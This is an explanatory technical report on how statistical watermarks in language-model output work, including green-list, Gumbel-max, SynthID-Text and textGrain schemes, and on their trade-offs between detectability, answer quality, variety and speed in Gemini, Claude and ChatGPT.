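# Detectability and quality when marking AI-generated text, code and agent actions

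## How a statistical watermark works and where it can cost quality

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers do not notice it, but a detector with the right secret key can test for it. Companies that run language models use watermarks to establish provenance, meaning where content came from and what has happened to it since. For example, a teacher may want to know whether a chatbot wrote an essay, and a company collecting web pages to train its next model may want to leave out the machine-written ones.

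AI-generated text can also be detected without a watermark. A provider can keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies later, or someone can train a classifier to guess from style alone whether a text is AI-generated. Classifiers need no help from the provider, but nobody can guarantee a limit on how often they are wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled on the podcast AXRP (2023) that early ones flagged the American Declaration of Independence as possibly AI-generated.

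To watermark text, the provider embeds a signal in the random choices that the software already makes as it picks each word. An essay contains hundreds of these choices, but a date, a line of code or an instruction to a payment system contains very few, and a wrong choice there does more harm than an odd adjective in an essay.

### How a model picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and each extra point of difference between two tokens multiplies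 the odds by e. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again for the next position.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature. At temperature 0.5, the scores of 3 and 1 become 6 and 2, and the top-scoring token's probability rises from 88% to 98%. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 73%. Scores can't be divided by zero, so by convention temperature zero means the software skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token. The same prompt should then give the same text every time.

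Entropy measures how uncertain the next choice is. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the candidate tokens. A toss-up between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits, and a certainty has none. In ordinary prose, entropy varies widely from word to word. Aaronson said on AXRP that GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". A request for the first 200 prime numbers leaves almost nothing to choose except the spacing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loop that adds up the elements of an array, where a human and a machine would finish the line the same way after the first few characters.

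### The green list

The same paper set out the scheme against which later researchers commonly compare their own. It raises the probability of a secret, constantly changing part of the vocabulary. For each new token:

1. The software takes the token just before it (or the last few) and feeds it, with a secret key, into a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
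2. That number starts off a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest. A common choice for γ is one half.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. Softmax turns the new scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token as usual.

To test a finished text, the detector repeats the first two steps at each position and counts how many tokens are green. It needs the key and the text, but neither the model nor the prompt. Someone who writes without the key will hit green tokens at the rate γ, by luck. If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector computes

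z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of green tokens above what luck would produce on average, measured in standard deviations. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, luck produces about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 120 green tokens has z ≈ 2.8, which about one unmarked text in 400 would also reach. A text with 150 has z ≈ 7.1, which around one unmarked text in a trillion would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, or 129 green tokens out of 200, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. These figures assume that each token's colour is independent of the others. In a text that repeats "Barack Obama" twenty times, "Obama" gets the same colour each time, so they advise counting a repeated pair only once.

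They tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, which continued about 500 news-like passages by 200 tokens each with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Low entropy caused nearly all the misses, and the detector missed none of the three quarters of texts with the most entropy. In one missed text they print, the model had repeated a news story almost word for word. Another was an ice-hockey report full of formatted dates and times.

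### What the bonus does to a right answer

With δ = 2, the scheme multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², about 7.4. If two words are equally good and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88% without any loss of quality.

Now suppose the right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has the remaining 1%. If the right token is red and the wrong one is green, the watermark raises the wrong token's weight from 0.01 to 0.074 and leaves the right one's at 0.99. The chance of an error rises from 1% to about 7% (0.074 divided by 1.064).

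Colours are assigned at random, so the opposite case is equally likely, and it lowers the error rate to 0.14%. In the remaining half of cases, both tokens have the same colour and the error rate stays the same. Because the gains are much smaller than the losses, the average error rate over all colourings is about 2.3%, more than twice the rate without the watermark. A text with twenty such decisions would contain at least one error 37% of the time with the watermark, compared with 18% without it.

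Kirchenbauer and colleagues say the bonus has almost no effect where one word is clearly best, which is fair as a statement about fluency. They designed it to replace a cruder rule that banned red tokens outright, so that "Obama" could not follow "Barack" if it was red. With a bonus, the model still usually chooses the right token, but the chance of an error depends on how confident it was. At 99.99% confidence, the worst-case error rate is 0.07%, which few users would ever notice. At 90%, it is 45%. The damage is therefore concentrated in tokens where the model is fairly sure of the right answer but not certain, including many names, figures and function arguments.

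### Replacing the dice

Aaronson found a way round this in the autumn of 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. He never published a paper on it, but he described the idea that November: Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, proposed to leave the model's probabilities as they are and change only where the randomness comes from. An ordinary system draws each token with a random-number generator. In his scheme, now usually known as Gumbel-max, a keyed function of the recent tokens gives each candidate i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives that candidate the probability pᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

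rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

If two candidates each have a 50% probability, this squares both their numbers, and the token with the larger result is chosen. If the right token has a 99% probability and the wrong one has 1%, this raises the wrong token's number to the hundredth power. Even 0.95 shrinks to 0.006, so the wrong token needs a number extremely close to 1 to be chosen, which happens exactly 1% of the time.

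*TextSeal* (2026) gives a short proof. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln r behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of 1, such as a click of a Geiger counter. Dividing it by pᵢ gives a waiting time for an event with rate pᵢ, so the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) has the shortest wait. The chance that a particular event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so token i is chosen with probability pᵢ.

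A detector does not know the probabilities, because it does not have the prompt. It does not need them. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unmarked text each term averages 1. In marked text the winners tend to have high numbers, and the average rises with the amount of choice: 1.5 for a token picked from two equal options, 2.9 for one picked from ten. For a token that was certain anyway it stays at 1. (SynthID-Text, the scheme behind the watermarks in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, picks its tokens by a tournament between sampled candidates, with the same aim.)

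### What "distribution-preserving" promises

Such schemes are called distribution-preserving, distortion-free, unbiased or non-distortionary. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) requires that for a single response, averaged over all possible keys, every text has the same probability as under ordinary sampling. In the 99% example, the error stays at 1%. More generally, if someone grades one response per question, the expected grade stays the same, whether the response is an essay, a proof or a program.

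Many people doubt this. After Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text, the technology blogger John Gruber doubted that anyone could put a detectable signal into the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, replied that the "original document" was only a probability distribution from which the software had yet to draw. He is right about the quality on average, but the guarantee doesn't cover two things that users might reasonably expect.

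One is getting the same answer as the unmarked model. A marked model will often word its reply differently, and it may get some questions right that the unmarked model got wrong, and others wrong that the unmarked model got right. On a benchmark of a few hundred questions, chance alone can easily put their scores a few points apart in either direction.

A watermark can also reduce variety. *MirrorMark* (2026) points out that the plain Gumbel-max rule gives only one response per prompt and key, because the key and the preceding tokens fix the random numbers. A user who asks for a second version gets the first one again. Providers also don't draw a new key for every request, so in practice the averaging "over keys" comes from different contexts, as each new run of tokens produces fresh numbers. This works well as long as prompts differ. If a company sends one fixed prompt a million times, it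 gets the same response every time, and if that response contains the error that had a 1% chance of appearing, so does every copy.

Contexts can repeat inside one response too. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, for lists, using a version of Aaronson's scheme that hashed only the previous token. Every item followed the same comma or line break and so started from the same pseudorandom numbers, which made the lists highly repetitive. Hashing the last four tokens helped a lot, but some text was still noticeably repetitive. For this reason, they do not consider hashed schemes distortion-free.

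The usual fix is to switch off the watermark whenever the recent tokens have already served as a context in the same response. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, show that this restores the guarantee for a whole response. They also clarify the competing definitions of the guarantee. The weakest covers a single token, the next a single response, and the strongest a series of responses. A provider that wants the strongest must also remember the contexts of earlier responses, which takes more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid hashing by starting each response at a random point in one long list of secret numbers. Replies then vary, but the detector has to search the whole list. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's textGrain limits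 how much entropy the key may use and leaves the rest to real randomness.

### No choice, no mark

At temperature zero, the top token has a probability of 1 and all others have 0. The Gumbel-max rule then picks the top token whatever random numbers the key produces, so the text carries no trace of the key. The same is true of any watermark that preserves the model's output distribution, because only one text is possible and the model would also produce it without the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove more generally that the less freedom a model has in choosing its tokens, the closer any such watermark comes to being undetectable, even with the key.

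A green list can leave a mark at temperature zero, because it adds the bonus before the software picks the highest-scoring token. With a bonus of δ = 2, a green token beats the top-scoring red token whenever it is at least 14% as likely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.6% of watermarked texts when they searched for the most probable sequence instead of sampling randomly. However, the watermark changes the output, and people often choose temperature zero because they want the model's first choice.

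The watermark signal weakens steeply as word choices become more predictable. Aaronson told AXRP that the number of tokens a detector needs grows as one over the square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the text required. Under his detection score, a text made entirely of 50-50 choices between two words would reach z = 4 after about 64 tokens, while one made entirely of 99-to-1 choices would need nearly 7,000.

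Better engineering can close only part of that gap. *TextSeal2* (2026) proves that no distribution-preserving scheme can extract more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. To catch every marked command while flagging only one unmarked command in 100, a detector needs at least 6.6 bits of evidence. If a short command to a piece of software has only 3 bits of entropy in total, the detector could catch at most about 60% of marked commands, and only if the watermark used up all the randomness. Theorists also build the need for entropy into their definitions. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) requires a watermark to survive editing only in outputs that contain a long enough stretch with enough uncertain tokens. Some watermarks for code also skip any token whose entropy is below a threshold.

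Real responses have less entropy than the early experiments suggest. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured the average probability that a model had left for tokens other than the one it chose. It was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, which both continue a text, but 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which answers requests. With the first two, 35 tokens were enough for reliable detection even after 40% of them had been randomly changed. With Alpaca, only about a quarter of the responses were detectable at a significance level of 1%, although their median length was around 100 tokens. A green list with δ = 2 did better on Alpaca. The researchers attribute most of its lead to distortion, which made the responses less predictable than normal and so left more room for a mark. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to have less entropy in their choice of next token, and that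 training on human feedback can reduce it further. Detection figures from the small models of 2023 therefore probably overstate how well the same schemes would work on a current model.

### Measuring detection and damage

The standard measure of detection is the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of marked texts a detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1 in 100 unmarked ones. Many papers also give the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly picked marked text scores higher than a randomly picked unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC includes thresholds that would flag half of all unmarked texts, a detector can do well on it and still catch few marked texts at a threshold anyone would use.

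Laboratory tests conventionally use a false-positive rate of 1%, but at that rate most alarms are false when watermarked documents are rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 0.1% carry a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than half are correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one alarm in twelve is correct.

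Perplexity is the most common measure of damage to the text. *SimpleMark* (2026) describes it as "how surprised a model is by its output". A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model, often larger than the model that wrote the text, was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to pick among ten equally likely ones. A green list typically raises perplexity by 5 to 10% at δ = 1 and γ = 0.25. Perplexity does not directly measure whether readers would mind the change. The watermark in *Look It Up* (2026), which also adds a bias to the scores, raised perplexity too, but it made the texts of Llama 2 7B more varied and less repetitive, and a language model acting as judge slightly favored the marked texts for authenticity.

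Perplexity is close to useless for catching errors in facts and programs. Suppose a 200-token answer gets one digit of a year wrong, and the scoring model gave the wrong token a probability of 1% and the right one 99%. The error raises the answer's perplexity by only 2.3%, less than the ordinary effect of a weak green list. If the scoring model gives both digits about the same probability, perplexity may not change at all. In the loop that adds up an array, changing "<" to "<=" makes the program read one element past the end. The line is as fluent as before, so a judge asked about style would not catch the error. Such errors can be found only by checking the fact or running the code.

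The usual measure for code is pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Pass@1 is closest to what a user gets from a single request, and larger values of k can hide a loss of quality. If a watermark cut the chance of a correct program from 50% to 40% on every problem, pass@1 would fall by ten points, but pass@10 would fall only from 99.9% to 99.4%, assuming ten independent attempts. The guarantee of a distribution-preserving scheme covers pass@1, which grades a single response, but not pass@10. Under a plain Gumbel-max rule with one key, all ten programs for a given prompt are identical, so pass@10 drops to the level of pass@1 even though no individual program has become worse.

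## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024 with a scheme called SynthID-Text, which its researchers believe was the first text watermark used on such a scale. Anthropic announced a version of the scheme for Claude in August 2026. Both companies say the watermark does not make answers worse. The proof behind that claim covers every kind of output, including programs. The evidence from users is narrower because it comes from ratings of chat answers, and the people giving those ratings would miss many of the errors that matter in code and data.

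### How the tournament works

Like Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text starts by hashing the last few tokens (four in Google's experiments) with a secret key. Gumbel-max uses the result to give each candidate token one number, while SynthID-Text gives each candidate several scores of 0 or 1, one for each round of a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate the method with three rounds and eight entrants.

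Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and". It gives "grey" a probability of 50%, and "overcast" and "windy" 25% each. The key and the last four tokens happen to produce these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The software draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word usually enters several times. Say it draws "grey" four times and the other two words twice each, then pairs them at random:

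1. In round 1, "grey" meets "grey" in one match and "overcast" meets "overcast" in another, so those words go through whatever their scores. The other two matches are between "grey" and "windy". Both words score 1, so a coin toss settles each match, and each word wins one.
2. In round 2, "overcast" and "windy" each meet a "grey" and win by 1 to 0.
3. In the final, "overcast" beats "windy" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word.

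The winner's three scores average two thirds, while a word chosen without the key would average one half. The detector recomputes every token's scores and averages them. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, which gives 6,000 scores for a 200-token text. If those scores were independent, unmarked text would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.0065, and an average of 0.52 would be about three standard deviations above that.

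Thirty rounds would need more than a billion entrants, so the software can calculate the result of each round instead of playing it. If a word has probability p and score g, its probability after the round is p(1 + g − s), where s is the total probability of all words that score 1. In round 1 above, s is 0.75. "Grey" rises from 50% to 62.5%, "windy" rises from 25% to about 31%, and "overcast" drops from 25% to about 6%. Later rounds add a weaker signal because every round reduces the entropy. When the model is certain of a word, all the entrants are that word and the key has no influence.

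### Two entrants per match, or more

The key changes the odds in any one context. The guarantee that these changes cancel out over many contexts depends on each match having exactly two entrants. For example, if a right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%, two random entrants will be one of each 1.98% of the time. Each token has the higher score equally often, so the wrong one wins half of these matches, or 0.99%. Both entrants are wrong another 0.01% of the time, which brings the total to 1%, the same as without the watermark. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

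With three entrants per match, the error rate rises because a single wrong token has three chances to enter the match and wins whenever it outscores the other two. The rate is about 1.24% after one round and increases with further rounds. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting distortionary and suggest it for cases where strong detection matters more than quality. On 200-token answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google, it detected substantially more marked texts than a green list that had the same effect on perplexity. Gemini uses the two-entrant setting. In tests on small open models, that setting also outperformed Gumbel-max on texts of equal length, with the biggest lead at low temperatures.

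The guarantee for a whole response also requires repeated-context masking, which switches off the watermark whenever a four-token context repeats. In most of their experiments, Google's researchers cleared the list of used contexts after each response. Clearing the list reduces variety between responses somewhat, because a second answer to the same prompt starts with the same contexts and the same scores. The tournament limits this loss because the entrants and the coin tosses are still random, and the researchers found that it reduced variety less than Gumbel-max did at the same detection rate.

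### What the watermark costs in speed

The tournament adds almost no time. On Google's hardware, Gemma 7B-IT took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with 30 tournament rounds, an increase of 0.57%. That adds less than a twentieth of a second to a 500-token answer, which takes nearly eight seconds to generate. Gumbel-max added 0.26% and a green list 0.28%. The extra work stays the same as models grow, so its share of the total shrinks.

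Watermarking can cause a larger slowdown when combined with speculative sampling, a common way to make large models faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. This saves time only if the large model accepts most proposals. Suppose both models give two words a 50% chance each. Without a watermark, the large model can accept every proposal because the two models' probabilities match. A strong watermark in effect determines which word the large model will accept, and a draft model without the key would propose that word only half the time.

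If the draft model proposes three tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, one check yields an average of about 2.95 tokens, including one the large model supplies itself. At 60%, it yields 2.18, so the same text needs about a third more checks. Hu and Huang (2024) proved that no method can keep both the strongest possible watermark and the full speed of speculative sampling. In *Improve the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this conflict as an obstacle to deployment and look for ways to ease it.

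Dathathri and colleagues offer one version of their algorithm that keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow down generation, and another that keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect. They tested the fast version with Gemma 7B-IT as the large model and Gemma 2B-IT as the draft model, and the large model accepted about as many of the draft model's proposals as it did without a watermark. So a provider can correctly report no loss of speed even if the watermark has become harder to detect, which would matter most in short outputs, where the signal is already weak.

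### What Gemini's users could notice

In their largest test, Google's researchers sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They compared the shares of ratings that were thumbs-up and thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were statistically insignificant and well within the 95% confidence intervals.

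The experiment had fewer ratings than its 20 million responses, because most people never rate an answer. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of ratings or the width of the confidence intervals. If 1% of responses were rated and 80% of those ratings were positive, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±0.35 percentage points. The result would still be good evidence that the watermark doesn't make chat answers noticeably worse.

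Google's comparison of user ratings is much weaker evidence about rare errors. Suppose that 2% of the rated responses were programs, that the watermark broke an extra 5% of those, and that one in ten of the affected users gave a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. The overall thumbs-down rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points, no more than the differences Google found. A user who copies a program out of the chat may not run it until later, and a user who asks for a town's population usually can't tell that a digit is wrong. If the model sends a malformed tool call (a structured message asking other software to do something), the user may see only a slow or vague answer.

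The second test was smaller and more controlled. Human raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for explanations several sentences long. They judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not ties were counted. If raters had called no ties, a test of this size could have detected an overall preference of about 52 to 48. The answers were explanatory prose, so the test did not measure whether marking affects the correctness of code or tool calls.

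Dathathri and colleagues also found no significant change in perplexity or in scores on automated benchmarks, which do check answers. But for programs and tool calls, the best reason to expect no loss of quality is the proof about two-entrant matches. It applies to the correctness of code as well as the quality of prose, as long as the provider implements the scheme correctly and grades one response at a time.

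### Claude's version

Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words, which suggests that it uses the two-entrant setting. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

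Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a support page that the company keeps up to date, lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the announcement. The watermark covers text from the Claude apps, the developer API and the programming tool Claude Code, as well as from Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Replies that a developer's software feeds straight into a database therefore carry the same watermark as replies in a chat. For supported image and other files, Claude attaches signed metadata.

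Anthropic says that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =" or the word "Mathematica" in the title of Newton's *Principia*. It also says that code generally has less watermarking than other text, and that the mark can use arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. The tournament produces this effect without a switch that turns the watermark off for important tokens, because if the model is practically certain of "4", every entrant is "4".

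The two explanations differ when the model is unsure of a fact. Suppose it gives one year for a battle a probability of 60% and another year 40%. Only one can be right, so this is hardly one of the "low-stakes" choices that Anthropic describes. But the tournament works from probabilities and treats a choice between two dates the same way as a choice between two adjectives, so the key will influence which year appears. Averaged over many contexts, the wrong year should appear no more often than it would without the watermark. Anthropic has not described any extra rule that would exclude factual choices from watermarking.

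Anthropic offers little evidence of its own that the watermark preserves quality. It says internal testing showed no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but gives no figures. It also cites Google's thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side comparison. Neither the August explanation nor the support page gives scores for Claude with and without the watermark on programming, factual questions or agent tasks, and neither mentions tool calls. Anthropic says the effect on code will be negligible "by definition", which is a fair inference from the design, but pass rates would have shown whether it is true.

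The detector is also still in private preview, open only to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anyone else can only register interest. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, quotes Aaronson as "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools. A positive result means only that Claude probably handled the text at some point, which could include translating or heavily editing something a person wrote.

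### Sampling settings on older models

The support page also warns that text from six of the 19 models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k from its default. The six are Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6. Top_k and top_p remove unlikely tokens before the model draws one. Top_k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

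A developer might lower the temperature to get the same answer every time when extracting invoice numbers, or raise it to get more variety when generating product names. Lower settings leave less entropy for any watermark, but this can't fully explain the limit, since raising the temperature normally adds entropy. SynthID-Text as published also works at any temperature above zero, any top_p above zero and any top_k of at least two. The limit therefore probably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to these older models, which the company has not explained.

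A developer who runs Haiku 4.5 at a low temperature cannot count on the text being marked and may need another way to label it. A negative test result is also weaker evidence that Claude didn't write a text, because Claude may have written it under settings that left no signal. The other 13 models have no such warning, but at a temperature of zero no distribution-preserving watermark can leave a trace in their text either.

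### The dispute over worse writing

The writer John Gruber objected to Claude's watermark in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), arguing that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber wants a language model to pick the best word at every point, within the limits of time and cost, and thinks any other influence on the choice sacrifices quality.

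Gruber is right about synonyms, but an unmarked model also draws its words at random, so wanting the top choice every time is an objection to random sampling in general. He also describes the watermark as a lasting tilt towards words on a green list. His worry would be well founded for a green-list scheme, which does distort the model's probabilities. In a follow-up, he wrote that he hoped the change was harmless but thought it "highly unlikely".

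Several experts rejected the charge. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analysis who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi and a European Commission spokesperson agreed, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Their conclusion is sound for Claude, but the remark about short texts fits SynthID-Text poorly. A two-entrant tournament preserves the odds exactly, whether the text is a ten-word reply or an essay. The watermark is harder to detect in a short text, but quality would suffer only if a provider strengthened the watermark to compensate.

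The better criticism is that watermarking makes answers less varied. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, cites the supplement to Google's paper, which reports that watermarked answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than unwatermarked ones do. According to the supplement, this could lower the quality of a system that writes many answers and keeps the best. Keyvan argues that it also affects an ordinary user who dislikes a sentence and presses "retry", and that the human tests compared only single responses.

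The effect on a typical user is uncertain. Keyvan cites a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times to describe a trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened almost identically, while three of the unmarked model's answers opened differently. Five answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but its direction matches the supplement. Some users ask a model the same question several times and trust the most common answer. If the watermark makes the answers more alike, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

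### Why outsiders cannot measure the cost

The direct way to settle these arguments would be to give Claude the same tasks with and without the watermark. Researchers have done this with open models, where they can switch the watermark on and off. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), a November audit of Claude, notes that some of them found lower scores on practical tasks, weaker instruction-following or changes in alignment. Those results came from a range of schemes, so they are weak evidence about Claude's. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Claude because Anthropic does not offer the same model without its watermark.

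The audit had little other evidence. Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens its version hashes, how it changes its keys or exactly which repeated contexts it leaves unmarked, and Desyatirikov had no access to the detector. Even a working detector would show only whether a text carries the mark, not what the model would have written without it.

Substituting another Claude model doesn't work either, because its different training could easily change a test score by more than the watermark does. Nor does lowering the temperature on one of the six older models, which might weaken the watermark but would also change the answers directly.

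In September 2026, Anthropic's table still listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 without a text watermark, and by 8 November it listed both as marked. Outsiders who had saved a large set of test answers in September could have rerun the same tests after the change to make a rough before-and-after comparison. They would have had to trust that Anthropic had changed nothing else in the meantime. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the success rate from 80% to 79%, they would also have needed about 25,000 independent answers from each version. The table no longer lists any model without the watermark, so a new comparison of this kind would need Anthropic's help.

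## OpenAI's textGrain

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain, a watermark for text from ChatGPT and from its programming tool Codex. Like SynthID-Text, it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged on average. The provider can choose how much variety to give up for a stronger signal.

Under the plain Gumbel-max rule, a repeated prompt always gets the same answer. *TextSeal2* frames this problem in terms of how much of each choice's entropy the key accounts for. If the key accounts for all of it, the watermark is as strong as possible but repeated answers never vary, while if it accounts for none, answers vary as usual but carry no watermark. textGrain caps the key's share at β, a number between 0 and 1 called the entropy budget. For a choice with 2 bits of entropy and β = 0.5, the key may account for at most 1 bit, and ordinary random numbers supply the rest.

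### Blocks, columns and the coupling

For each new token:

1. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into B blocks. It adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
2. The same result fills a table of B rows and m columns with random-looking scores. It also selects one of the m columns, each with equal probability.
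3. The software computes a second table of the same shape, called a coupling, which holds probabilities. It puts as much probability as it can on the high-scoring cells. Each row must still add up to its block's probability and each column to 1/m, and the key must stay within its budget.
4. The software draws a block using the probabilities in the selected column, then a token from that block using the model's own probabilities. Both draws use fresh random numbers.

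Suppose a model has written "By evening the harbour was" and gives "quiet" and "calm" a probability of 50% each. The two words fall into different blocks, there are two columns, and β is 0.5. The key happens to give "quiet" its higher score in column 1 and "calm" its higher score in column 2. The coupling is then:

| Block containing | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | 44.5% | 5.5% |
| calm | 5.5% | 44.5% |

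The next word is "quiet" 89% of the time if the key selects column 1, and "calm" 89% of the time if it selects column 2. With β = 1, the favoured word would appear every time. With β = 0, every cell would hold 25% and the key would have no effect. The key also has no effect if both words are in the same block.

At β = 0.5, two answers to the same prompt agree on this word about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked model and 100% for Gumbel-max. Two answers would match on ten such choices in a row 11% of the time, compared with about 0.1% without a watermark.

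In symbols, let p(w) be the model's probability for token w, P(b) the total for block b, G(b, j) the block's score in column j, and H the entropy of the next token. The coupling π is the table that makes

Σ π(b, j) G(b, j)

as large as possible, with rows that add up to P(b), columns that add up to 1/m, and

Σ π(b, j) log₂ [m π(b, j) / P(b)] ≤ βH

The left side of the last condition is the mutual information between block and column, which is the average number of bits of information the selected column gives about the block. If the key selects column j, a token w in block b has probability m π(b, j) p(w) / P(b). The average of this probability over all m columns is exactly p(w), whatever scores the key produces.

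### Effects on code and agent tasks

The watermark should therefore leave the expected score of a single program or agent action unchanged. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published benchmark results for marked and unmarked outputs. Comparing them mainly tests whether the software implements the scheme correctly, since the math already shows that the average score should not change.

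The French company Mistral tested a different distribution-preserving watermark, Keyrings, on tasks closer to an agent's work. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports no significant difference on quality or agent benchmarks. The result supports the general principle, but it can't rule out a fault in OpenAI's software.

The loss of variety can lower the score on tasks that allow several attempts. If a program works or fails depending on one choice between two equally likely tokens, a single attempt succeeds half the time under any of these schemes. With ten attempts, an unmarked model produces at least one working program 99.9% of the time. Gumbel-max produces the same program ten times and stays at 50%. textGrain with β = 0.5 and two columns reaches about 84%. When the key favours the right token, at least one of the ten attempts almost certainly works, and when it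 favours the wrong one, the chance is 69%.

Most real programs depend on many choices, and once two attempts diverge, the key produces different scores for each, so the loss would usually be smaller. To show how large it is, OpenAI would need to report pass@10 or a similar score at the β it uses in Codex.

### Length, subject and editing

The detector rebuilds the blocks, scores and selected column for each token. It looks up the score of the token's block in that column and converts it into a percentile Y between 0 and 1. In OpenAI's technical report, Li and colleagues propose adding up −ln(1 − Y) over the text. This is the same sum that Aaronson used for Gumbel-max, so 200 unmarked tokens again give a total of about 200. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector needs a total of at least 234 for 200 tokens, or 1.17 per token. For 400 tokens, 1.12 per token is enough.

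With a target of 1% false positives, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of watermarked passages about psychology at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If all passages carried an equally strong signal, doubling the length should have raised detection from 80% to about 98%. It reached only about 95%, probably because some passages are so predictable that extra length helps them less.

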